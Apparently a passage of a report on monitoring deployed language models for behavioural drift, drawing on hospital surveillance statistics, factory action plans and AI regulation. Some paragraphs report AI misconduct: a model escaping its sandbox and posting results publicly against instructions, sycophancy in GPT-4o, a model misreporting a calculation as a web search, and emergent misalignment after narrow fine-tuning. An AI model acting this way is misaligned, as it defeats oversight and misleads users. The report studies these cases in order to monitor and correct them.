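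To predict the current week's count, the method uses 35 past counts, taken from the same week in each of the previous five years and the three weeks before and after it. It fits a regression to these counts, allowing for a long-term trend and for more variation than chance alone would produce. It then sets an upper limit that about one ordinary week in 200 would exceed.

Past outbreaks would push this limit too high, so the method fits the regression twice. After the first fit, it calculates how many standard deviations, s, each past week was above its predicted value. In the second fit, weeks with s above 1 get a weight proportional to 1 ÷ s², so a week four standard deviations above its predicted value gets a sixteenth of the weight of a normal week.

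Suppose an outbreak produced 50 cases in one of 35 past weeks, and the other 34 weeks averaged 10 cases with a variance of 15. If the outbreak week kept its full weight, the alarm limit would be about 37 cases. The reweighting gives that week about a fourteenth of its normal weight, which lowers the limit to about 23. The outbreak hardly changes the average, but at full weight it greatly increases the estimated variance.

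A 2013 revision gives less weight to a week only if its count is more than 2.58 standard deviations above the expected level. The original rule also gave less weight to many ordinary busy weeks, which made the limits too low and caused too many false alarms.

Unlike the 30-day moving baseline that failed to detect a slow rise in refusals, this method uses only data from previous years, so a rise that began this spring can't enter its own baseline until next spring. But few versions of a model stay in service for a year, let alone five. A developer could still use the method for requests, which vary by season regardless of which model answers them. The pharmacy chain could learn from several winters how many medicine questions to expect in January, and separately estimate how the current model handles each type of question.

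One unusual year makes a poor baseline. A government plan to halve infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA set each hospital's targets from its count in 2003–04 (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, 2012). Taunton and Somerset had 23 cases that year, down from 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases over the next three years and missed its target each time, largely because the baseline count had been low by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend averaging several periods or, if there is only one, moving the estimate partway toward the average of all hospitals.

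### What investigators found after hospital mortality alerts

England has monitored hospital deaths with CUSUM charts since 2007, on a scale few other systems match. The national regulator, now the Care Quality Commission (CQC), divided patients into about 1,200 groups at each of 160 trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. The resulting charts, up to 200,000 of them, produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Of 85 alerts in the year to July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospitals and closed the rest after an internal check.

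Mid Staffordshire shows how a hospital can explain away a real problem. From mid-2007, its death rates triggered alerts for several groups of patients, and the trust repeatedly blamed coding, the way its clerks recorded diagnoses. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and many failures in how the hospital was run. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted its stroke deaths on two charts, one comparing them with its own past and the other with other hospitals. Both charts crossed the warning threshold in the third quarter of 2007 and the alarm threshold two quarters later.

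Imperial College runs a second system, which covers 122 diagnoses and procedures. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, went through the regulator's files on 204 of its alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had asked hospitals to investigate 154 of them, and these were the hospitals' conclusions:

| Finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
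| Problems in care and in coding | 55 | 36% |
| Coding problems only | 22 | 14% |
| Unusual mix of patients | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement needed | 17 | 11% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

Hospitals found something to improve in their care after 69% of the alerts, but they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes after only 25%.

Even the 25% is hard to interpret. Cecil and colleagues had no comparison with hospitals that received no alert, and reviewers who know about an alert look harder for faults, which most hospitals have. Reviewers of case notes elsewhere judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found such deaths at every hospital they sampled. Hospitals with repeated alerts for the same condition also reported care problems less often (52%) than those with single alerts (75%), although a persistent fault should cause repeated alerts.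 The numbers are small, but reviewers may have found the problems simply by reading the notes, which the alert prompted them to do.

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, followed 172 alerts and estimated that the risk of death fell by 61% over the next nine months. The timing makes it doubtful that the alerts caused most of the fall. In the three months up to an alert, the affected groups averaged 3.8 deaths a month, compared with an expected 2.0. In the following three months they averaged 2.5, so more than two-thirds of the excess had already gone. The letters notifying hospitals typically went out only at the end of those three months.

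Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves. Regression to the mean is another explanation, because a chart tends to raise its alarm after a run of bad luck, and average luck follows. Cecil and colleagues estimated that chance alone could account for 49 of the 255 alerts from those years, or about one in five, and said that the true share might be higher. Similarly, a developer who rolls back a model after an alarm and then sees refusals fall cannot be sure the rollback was the cause, unless some users stay on the newer version for comparison.

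Critics have objected most strongly to overall hospital death rates. In 2010 Richard Lilford and Peter Pronovost called judging hospitals by them "a bad idea that just won't go away". Combining more measures didn't solve the problem. The CQC later merged 150 indicators into one unweighted score per trust, but across 103 inspections the score did not predict what the inspectors found. Such a score can hide a bad department behind a good one, just as an average over seven traits hid changes in Kaplan's models. A hospital can at least use the Imperial system's alerts to identify which patients' notes to read.

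### A newer system for maternity units

NHS England took a narrower approach after an inquiry into deaths at East Kent's maternity units. Its *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) reports the national rollout of the Maternity Outcomes Signal System, or MOSS, which counts only stillbirths and deaths within 28 days of birth among full-term babies. According to *Annex 4*, NHS England chose these deaths because poor care often causes them, known medical conditions seldom do, and hospitals record them consistently.

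The data refresh every day. For each unit, the CUSUM adds the number of deaths in a period and subtracts an allowance,

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)

where μ₀ is the number expected at the national rate and μ₁ is twice that. A unit that expects one death per period has an allowance of 1.44, so a single death lowers its total by 0.44 and three deaths raise it by 1.56. This is a standard way to design a CUSUM for rare events, and it would suit a rare fault in a language model too.

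MOSS has an amber threshold with an average run length of 20 and a red one with an average run length of 100. NHS England tells hospitals that an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase is real, but that doesn't follow from the threshold. If 100 units were all safe, about five would falsely signal amber in a typical period. The share of signals that are real depends on how many units have actually got worse, which is the same base-rate problem Axelsson described in detecting network intrusions.

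Frequent false signals are easier to accept here because the first response is modest. After a signal, the unit's own leaders must complete a safety check within eight working days, and NHS England stresses that a signal does not necessarily mean the unit is unsafe.

According to Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies*, MOSS would have signaled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all of which had serious failures. This is encouraging, but a test on known failures can't show how often MOSS would have signaled at safe units.

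### What carries over to language models

Risk adjustment carries over almost unchanged. The pharmacy assistant normally refuses 35% of medicine questions and 5% of other questions. If the chain wants to detect a doubling of the odds of refusal, Steiner and colleagues' formula gives these scores:

| | Medicine question | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | +0.39 | +0.64 |
| Answered | −0.30 | −0.05 |

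When flu season brings more medicine questions, an unadjusted chart with enough data will raise an alarm. On the adjusted chart, an average medicine question lowers the total by 0.06 and an average other question lowers it by 0.01, so more medicine questions don't push the total toward an alarm. If the assistant became more reluctant to answer, both averages would rise, and if its odds of declining doubled, both would be positive.

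Surgeons assess a patient's risk before the operation, and an operator should likewise classify a request before looking at the reply. This is easy for the first message in a conversation, but later messages depend partly on the model's earlier replies. If an update makes the assistant vague and customers respond with harder follow-up questions, adjusting for the difficulty of those questions would hide some of the harm. It is safer to adjust only for what was known when the conversation began.

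Deployed models have a counterpart to the care homes. If a developer sells its model to a large new customer whose users ask mostly about medication, refusals will rise, and the monitoring data may not show why. Investigators should therefore check early for new sources of traffic. But as with the care homes, someone still has to check that the model serves those users well.

A bigger difficulty is finding a suitable outcome to measure. Death is unambiguous, and hospitals record it whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A language model's user may believe a bad answer and never come back, leaving no record of the error. Refusals are easy to count, but a refusal can be the right reply, and thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery in GPT-4o. Developers could usefully adapt NHS England's reasons for choosing its outcomes. A good measure should usually reflect the model's own performance, seldom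 depend on who is asking, and come from consistent records. The share of generated code that passes its tests does well on all three criteria, but it is hard to think of any measure that does for advice about a personal problem.

The other large difference is that hospitals mostly fail separately. When one trust gets worse, about 160 others provide a baseline. An update can change every copy of a model on the same day, so comparing one customer's refusal rate with the average across customers, as MOSS compares a unit with the national rate, would not detect the change. Detecting it would require a comparison with the model's own past or with customers who have not yet received the update. A gradual release is therefore worthwhile for measurement alone, because it preserves a comparison group for a while.

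A shared update also produces evidence quickly. The heart center took about 11 weeks to treat the 215 patients its chart needed, while a service with 100,000 conversations a day reaches 215 conversations in about three minutes. That speed helps only if the operator measures something that matters, and any harm accumulates just as fast.

### AI medical devices after release

Hospitals now use AI to predict illness, read scans and draft notes, so they face these problems directly. Wong and colleagues (2021) tracked a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across 24 American hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients the model was responding to. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its sepsis model off in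 April 2020. A chart of alerts per patient would have shown the change quickly, and that warning would have been useful even though the model itself had not changed.

Checking such a model against patients' outcomes is hard because doctors act on its predictions. If the model warns of sepsis and a doctor treats the patient in time, the patient may never develop it, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. The model therefore appears less accurate when doctors respond well. A system that drafts clinical notes is easier to monitor because doctors correct its drafts. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues used those corrections to detect a vendor's update.

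The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, has focused on changes that manufacturers plan. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get advance approval for future modifications through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan should describe each modification, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. A manufacturer that stays within the plan doesn't need a new application for each update.

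This is close to a baseline that moves only after approval, except that the approval is given in advance. It does not protect against unplanned changes, such as a new mix of patients. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers to explain how they would monitor performance after release. That September, in a request for comment that set no new requirements, it asked the public how to detect and measure declines in the performance of AI devices already in use, what should trigger further evaluation, and how people should respond.

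## What should follow a drift alarm

Like NHS England's maternity units, factories have a set procedure to follow after a signal. They call it an out-of-control action plan, a written sequence of checks and responses that staff agree on before any alarm. Without one, the people on duty must decide under pressure what to check, who may stop production and when to give up looking.

### Action plans in factories

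*Out of Control Action Plan*, course material from Università Parthenope in Naples, divides such a plan into three parts. The activator is the signal that starts the plan, such as a point outside the control limits. The checkpoints are possible special causes, listed in the order staff should check them. The terminators are the actions that remove each cause.

Staff will find the cause of a drift alarm fastest, on average, if they divide each possible cause's probability by the time it takes to check, and start with the highest result. Suppose a model's refusal rate has changed for one of three reasons. There is a 30% chance that someone edited the system prompt, which takes 15 minutes to check. There is a 20% chance that the requests changed, which takes an hour, and a 50% chance that the weights changed, which takes six hours. Here the rule puts the easiest check first, and staff need 4.0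 hours on average to find the cause. They would need 6.3 if they started with the most likely cause.

SPC for Excel's *My Process is Out of Control! Now What Do I Do?* assigns the search for a cause to the people closest to the process, sometimes with help from management. They can use what they learned while setting the baseline, which the textbook *Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* recommends recording in the action plan. The company with 2,000 probes a day could make the first entry in its own plan after it traced a day of 4% refusals to a search outage.

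A training slide on Elsmar, a website for quality engineers, advises staff to keep plotting data against the existing limits after they act, so that the chart shows whether the action worked. It also recommends investigating improvements, because staff who understand an improvement can make it permanent.

Drug manufacturers distinguish a broken limit from an unusual pattern. According to PharmTech's *OOS, OOT, OOC, and OOSC*, a result is out of specification when it exceeds a set limit, and official guidance prescribes the response. A result is out of trend when it differs from past data by enough to matter in practice. An AI company with heavy traffic needs a similar minimum for the size of a change, because across millions of replies even a rise in refusals from 8% to 8.1% would be statistically significant. The company could record such a change without starting the full plan.

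### Adapting the plan to a model

A plan for a language model could have five steps:

1. **Confirm the measurement.** Check that all the probes ran and that the software didn't count failed requests as refusals. Then score some saved replies from the baseline period again. If replies that once gave a refusal rate of 8% now give 10%, the scoring has changed and the model may not have.
2. **Rerun the probes.** Use a larger batch on the same day and another the next day, in case a server problem affected the first. If the change has gone, record the alarm and stop.
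3. **Find which part changed.** Test the requests, the surrounding software and the weights separately.
4. **Assess the harm.** Read the replies that changed, and check whether other behaviors have moved too.
5. **Choose a response,** and decide in advance what would end it.

For the third step, a company that has kept its old version can replay requests and replace one part of the system at a time. The pharmacy assistant's results might look like this:

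| Requests | Prompt and documents | Weights | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 8.0% |
| April | March | March | 8.3% |
| April | April | March | 8.4% |
| April | April | April | 10.0% |

The new weights account for 1.6 of the 2 points. With 10,000 requests in each row, chance typically moves the difference between two rows by up to about 0.4 points, so the two smaller steps may be due to chance. The company should also try the April weights with the March prompt. If refusals then fall back to about 8%, the problem comes from the combination of weights and prompt, and changing a line of the prompt may fix it without a rollback.

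*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses similar replays before it releases a model. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow such use, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. It also replayed a released model's own traffic through that same model to measure the error from the simulation itself, which was larger than the error from changes in what users asked. The pharmacy chain should therefore first replay March's requests through the March system and check that it gets about 8% again.

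Replaying an agent's work is harder, because repeating its actions could alter real files or send real messages. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses. A program built to detect simulated runs mistook them for real ones 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the model lacked this extra information. Guessing would give 50%.

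A customer of a closed model can test its own prompt and documents this way, but it can test the weights only if the provider still offers the old version under an exact name. Otherwise, the customer can report the unexplained part of the change to the provider, with examples.

In the fourth step, reviewers should read the requests that the old system answers and the new one refuses. A random sample of April's refusals would be a poor guide to harm, because the old system would have refused about eight in ten of those requests too. Running each request several times removes most of those that both versions sometimes answer and sometimes refuse. If reviewers read 100 of the remaining requests and find no harmful refusal, up to 3% of the new refusals could still be harmful. For an assistant with 10,000 requests a day and 200 extra refusals, that would be as many as six harmful refusals a day.

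### Choosing a response

The table lists five responses, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | Who should be able to order it | How reversible it is | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closer observation:** more probes and more reading of replies | The engineer on duty | Completely | A confirmed alarm |
| **Pausing a rollout** | The engineer on duty | Easily, at the cost of a delay | A confirmed difference between users with and without the new version |
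| **Restricting a function,** such as advice on doses | The manager of the product, or a deputy on call | Easily, but users go without it in the meantime | Replies that show plausible harm from one kind of request |
| **Rolling back** | A senior manager, or a deputy on call | Partly, if the company keeps both versions, but users experience two changes | A test showing that the old version removes the problem, and harm that outweighs the new version's improvements |
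| **Notifying users** | A senior manager, with legal and support staff | Not at all | Knowledge of who was affected, how, and what they should do |

The person who can pause a rollout should not have targets that depend on it. OpenAI's testers felt something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o, but the company launched it because the figures looked good.

Companies won't always use the responses in this order. If customers could be in danger, the company should warn them before rolling back the model. It can also tell business customers about a confirmed change before it knows the cause, so that they can check whether their own software still works.

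Sometimes a company has to act before it knows the cause. Let p be the chance that the change is harmful, H the harm per day that a response would then prevent, and C the cost per day of the response. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × H > C

A company can pause a rollout on much weaker evidence than it needs for a rollback if the pause costs much less. If there is a 10% chance that a change is doing $10,000 of harm a day, the expected harm is $1,000 a day. That justifies a pause that costs $300 a day, but a rollback that costs $5,000 a day is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 50%. The figures will be guesses, but agreeing on rough ones beforehand is easier than arguing about them during an alarm.

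Developers also need a rule for when to end their response to an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on a public website despite an instruction to post them only on Slack. After such incidents, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this check.

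The same sequence would suit a harmful drift, even though those incidents were misconduct rather than drift. A successful replay is a better reason to lift a restriction than a week without incidents, but it is not a perfect test because, as OpenAI notes, the model might not have attempted the same action a second time, with or without the safeguards.

### Two alarms of the same size

In an invented example, the pharmacy assistant's probes show refusals rising from 8% to 10% in May and then to 12% in September. Both times, staff find the scoring unchanged and get the same result from a larger batch. The probe questions are fixed, so a change in requests can't explain the increases.

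**May.** The change log shows that two days before the alarm, a pharmacist deleted the leaflets for 60 discontinued medicines from the assistant's documents. When an engineer restores them in a test copy, refusals return to 8%. Reviewers read the new refusals and find that the assistant now tells customers who ask about these medicines that it has no information and that they should ask a pharmacist, whereas before it gave them advice from outdated leaflets. The chain leaves the change in place, records the cause and starts a new baseline. The investigation takes half a day.

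In September, the chain moves a fifth of its customers to a new model version. The new version refuses 12% of probes, while the old one refuses 10%, the baseline since May, so the engineer on duty pauses the rollout. The prompt and documents haven't changed, and restoring the old weights removes the difference.

Reviewers then read 100 live requests that only the new version refuses. Seven come from people who may have taken too much of a medicine. The old version gave them the number of a poison helpline, while the new one only suggests asking a pharmacist, and several of the messages arrived at night, when the pharmacies were closed. The policy permits all of these refusals because the question does call for a pharmacist. The new version receives 2,000 requests a day and refuses about 40 that the old version would have answered. About three of those 40 come from people who may be in danger.

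The product manager immediately restricts the function, so that any message about a possible overdose gets a fixed reply with the emergency number. The chain rolls back the new version the same day and contacts the affected customers it can identify. It also updates its policy, which had never required giving the emergency number, to include that requirement, and writes test questions about overdoses for future releases.

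A rule checker would have found no violation in either month. Automatically rolling back after each alarm would have protected customers in September, but in May, rolling back the model would have achieved nothing, and rolling back the whole system would have brought back the outdated leaflets.

### Telling the model about the alarm

Software could also warn the model and leave it to correct itself. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) tested such a tool for coding agents. The tool compares each user request with short descriptions of good working habits and bad ones, such as assuming that a program works without checking it. If the request more closely resembles the bad habits, the tool adds a warning to the model's instructions. Wang calls this drift detection, but the tool evaluates the user's request and never compares the model's behavior with a baseline.

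The experiment used 20 risky requests and six models, including two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each model answered every request with and without the warning, which appeared for 19 of the 20. Another model, Kimi K2.6, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on four habits:

| Habit | Without the warning | With the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking before acting | 0.797 | 0.800 | +0.003 |
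| Refusing destructive actions | 0.848 | 0.822 | −0.027 |
| Refusing to write passwords into code | 0.875 | 0.868 | −0.007 |
| Refusing to invent earlier agreements | 0.800 | 0.871 | +0.071 |

The overall average rose by 0.010, which is well within the range expected by chance. Answers improved in 31 of the 120 comparisons, got worse in 28 and stayed about the same in the rest. The gain on invented agreements is statistically significant on its own, but with four habits tested, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine. The 120 comparisons also reuse the same 20 requests, so they are not independent.

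The small drop on destructive actions came mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell by 0.145. Wang suspects that the warning itself caused the drop, because it quotes the matching bad habit, which may be a command to delete a directory. That is plausible, but the average drop across the six models could be due to chance.

The evidence that the tool recognizes risky requests is also limited. In a test of 100 hand-written requests, half of them risky, it ranked a risky request as worse than a good one about 92% of the time. But Wang had improved the tool by adding examples based on requests it had got wrong in the same test. The paper's summary gives 83% for requests from real sessions, while a later section says those results are still to come.

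All 20 requests in the warning experiment were risky, so we don't know how false warnings would affect ordinary work. A warning is in effect an edit to the prompt, so a company should test it like any other prompt edit before using it to respond to alarms.

### What developers monitor now

Developers' public documents describe monitoring for defined misconduct, repeated tests for known problems, and monitoring for unexplained changes. There is plenty of public evidence for the first two and very little for the third.

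**Defined misconduct.** The monitor OpenAI added for its long-running model checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers monitoring of models in internal and public use, along with safeguards that block harmful requests.

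OpenAI also has a plan for safety incidents, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that resembles a factory's action plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then look for its root cause, scope and impact. They would probably decide that a harmless rise in refusals is not a safety incident and take it no further.

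**Known problems.** OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations for known risks alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI also measures how often each model follows the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o followed it 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures compare each version with a rulebook, not with the model's own earlier behavior. After the problems of spring 2026, Anthropic began testing every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which is another way to check for known problems.

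OpenAI's simulated deployments come close to a check for unexplained change. Between August 2025 and March 2026, they covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, and an automated search looked for other kinds. OpenAI estimates that this search would have found one new problem before release, in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

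OpenAI can repeat the same measurements on live traffic after a release to check its forecasts. If it kept doing this, it would have most of a drift monitor, with the forecast or the first weeks of real use as the baseline. The method would need to be more precise to detect small changes. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and a rise in refusals from 8% to 10% is only a factor of 1.25. The method also can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. But OpenAI notes that it could track any property of a model's replies, so it isn't limited to misconduct.

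Anthropic committed in 2025 to running quality evaluations continuously on its live servers, which could reveal an unplanned decline in quality. But there is no clear public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer monitors released models for unexplained behavioral change in general, with a stated baseline, alarm limits and a plan for alarms that look harmless. They may do this privately.

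The clearest public description is the advice Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its customers. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends building a baseline from production data over a representative period, including seasonal patterns, and using control charts to find significant departures from it. AWS notes that this baseline may differ from the limits a company set for release, which is the distinction between control limits and specification limits. AWS rates the risk of not following the recommendation as high. The guidance doesn't show how Amazon monitors its own models.

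Outsiders could do some of this work. OpenAI ran its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead of its own recent traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the recent traffic. That is too coarse to detect subtle drift but good enough to detect a large increase in a bad behavior.

### When a harmless change triggers a legal duty

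The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The table shows whether a lasting change in a model's behavior that harms nobody and breaks no rule would trigger a duty under the Act, California's law on frontier AI or US federal guidance.

| Provision | Trigger | Would a harmless, permitted change trigger it? |
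|---|---|---|
| EU: post-market monitoring of high-risk systems | Having such a system on the market | The provider must already be collecting and analyzing performance data, but the change alone requires no correction |
| EU: substantial modification of a high-risk system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Usually not |
| EU: serious incident | Serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
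| EU: updated report on a model with systemic risk | Reason to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Only if the change bears on severe risks |
| California: critical safety incident | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, with one exception for deception | Usually not |
| US: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | None, because it is voluntary | No, but it recommends monitoring behavior |

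Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. Article 15 requires such systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Together these provisions give providers a good legal reason to run a drift monitor, since they can hardly show consistency without comparing present behavior with past behavior. A provider must correct, withdraw or disable a system once it has reason to think the system no longer complies. Companies that use a high-risk system must also monitor it, and if they think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and suspend its use.

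A substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which is similar to how the FDA treats planned changes to medical devices. A provider that discovers unplanned drift would still have to investigate whether the system meets the requirements.

The provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The pharmacy assistant's May alarm would not count as a serious incident, but the September alarm could if an unanswered overdose question led to serious harm and the assistant was a high-risk system. A general customer assistant usually isn't high-risk, though it could be if it qualified as a medical device.

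The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A provider needs to check which date applies to its system, but the delay wouldn't change what counts as a serious incident or a substantial modification.

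The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and many use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under this system, a change in a model can trigger a duty before any harm occurs. OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model if, for example, further training materially changes the model's capabilities. It also reviews every six months whether its most capable models need an update, and may run lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

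But OpenAI's framework is about severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A drift monitor could justify an extra evaluation if it found, say, that a model had become more willing to help with cyberattacks, but not if it found only a slightly higher refusal rate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. It also generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lasting tendency toward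 such deception would be drift as well as misconduct.

NIST's framework, published in 2023, comes closer to drift monitoring than any of these laws. It recommends monitoring a system's functionality and behavior in production and assigning responsibility for switching off systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. The accompanying playbook lists control limits as one way to spot anomalies. But the framework leaves companies to decide which behaviors to track, how large a change should raise an alarm and who must respond.

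## Whether drift alone justifies intervention

Most laws let a company decide what to do when its model's behavior has changed but nobody has found a violation or an injured customer. It could treat confirmed drift as enough reason to correct the model, treat it only as a reason to investigate, or wait for a violation or demonstrated harm.

### Who holds which view

OpenAI comes closest to the first view. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it promised to hold back launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argues that if the expert testers collectively feel that something is off, anyone who wants to launch has to convince them otherwise. But both are talking about launches. Holding back a new version leaves users with the model they already have, while a rollback takes away one they may have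 started to rely on. The claim that drift in a deployed model can justify correction before anyone finds harm has no clear proponent.

Medicine regulators take the second view. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a safety signal as information suggesting a link between a medicine and an event, where the link is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". The event can be beneficial or harmful, and a change in how often a known side effect occurs can count. The regulator or company that detects a signal validates it first. After a separate confirmation step, an expert committee prioritizes the signal, assesses it and recommends what to do. The agency's *Signal management* lists outcomes ranging from no action to urgent safety restrictions. When the committee needs more data, it usually gives the manufacturer two months to reply and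 takes another 60 days to assess the answer. An AI company couldn't wait four months, but it could follow the same steps in the same order.

For language models, *RADE* similarly treats changed outcomes as a list of requests to inspect. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that developers need to explain the shift itself, not only each version separately, by studying the model just before and after the shift.

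The third view has defenders in debates about public policy. Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that no single law regulates how people build computers, but someone who uses one to commit a crime is liable. The firm's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* adds that "regulating harm aims straight at the target", while audits and impact assessments burden startups more than their richer rivals. The think tank R Street credits the success of American internet policy to Congress not trying to solve every hypothetical problem in advance.

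a16z invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the answer. And all of these texts are about what governments should require. Someone could agree with them completely and still want developers to roll back their own models early, so for a company's internal decisions this view has no clear owner either.

European law allows authorities to intervene when no rule is broken, at least for high-risk systems. Under *Article 82* of the AI Act, if a national authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the operator to remove that risk. A change in behavior alone isn't enough.

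### Arguments for acting early

People write rules against harms they have thought of. The pharmacy chain's policy required the assistant to give an emergency number only after reviewers found overdose questions going unanswered. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the company's written rules "just one component" of its safety strategy and acknowledges that model behavior alone can't mitigate every risk.

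Release tests have a different gap. They describe the model the developer tested, which, as Kaplan notes, may not be the model people are using a month later. He cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure computer code answered unrelated questions by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that training on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In both cases, a developer who tested the model only on the task it was being trained for would have missed the damage.

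These experiments show that narrow training can do unexpected harm, but not that it often does. The effect can also be small. Kaplan cites another study, by Dickson, in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it.

Small effects matter more when a model has many users. Suppose 200 million people a month ask a chatbot about a symptom, and after an update it leaves out sensible advice to see a doctor in one more reply per thousand. Then 200,000 more people a month go without that advice. None of them could tell that anything had changed, and a reviewer might find each reply defensible. Rao and colleagues cite the same concern about incident reports, which may miss a harm spread across thousands of people and invisible in any one of them. Anyone who wants to wait for demonstrated harm therefore faces a serious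 problem, because the evidence may appear only in aggregate data.

But scale magnifies benefits just as much. If the update also made the chatbot catch one more dangerous drug combination per thousand replies, a hasty rollback would take that help away from just as many people. A large audience is therefore a reason to find out quickly whether a change is good or bad, not to assume that it is bad.

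EU medical device law is a precedent for acting on a rate when no single event is serious. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks. So the manufacturer has to judge how an increase affects patients as well as whether it is real. Authorities can then assess the increase themselves and require the manufacturer to act.

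### Arguments against, and some replies

A rollback restores the old behavior, which may also have been bad. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update cites research on sycophancy that Anthropic published in 2023, two years earlier. The version that OpenAI restored was probably somewhat sycophantic too. A rollback still makes sense if the old version is better than the new one, even if neither is good, but someone has to compare them first.

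Many behavioral changes are improvements, and many others are mixed. *Machine Psychometrics* describes drift as an inherent property of deployed AI systems, not an incidental defect. Its examples include a model that becomes warmer but more sycophantic, and one that gets better at benchmarks but worse under social pressure. Approving a list of expected changes before a release helps, but some unlisted changes will also be improvements.

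Rollbacks also carry risks. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o so that it could keep its service stable and avoid introducing new problems, even though it was returning to a version it had already run.

A correction may also fail if nobody has diagnosed the problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested ways of reminding a model of its assigned persona during long simulated conversations. Using measurements of the model's behavior only to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating the reminder on a set schedule. Drift fell the most when the measurements determined what the reminder addressed, though it didn't stop. Similarly, a company that answers every alarm with the same rollback is using its monitor only to decide when to act, though this is only an analogy, because drift within a conversation is different from a change between versions.

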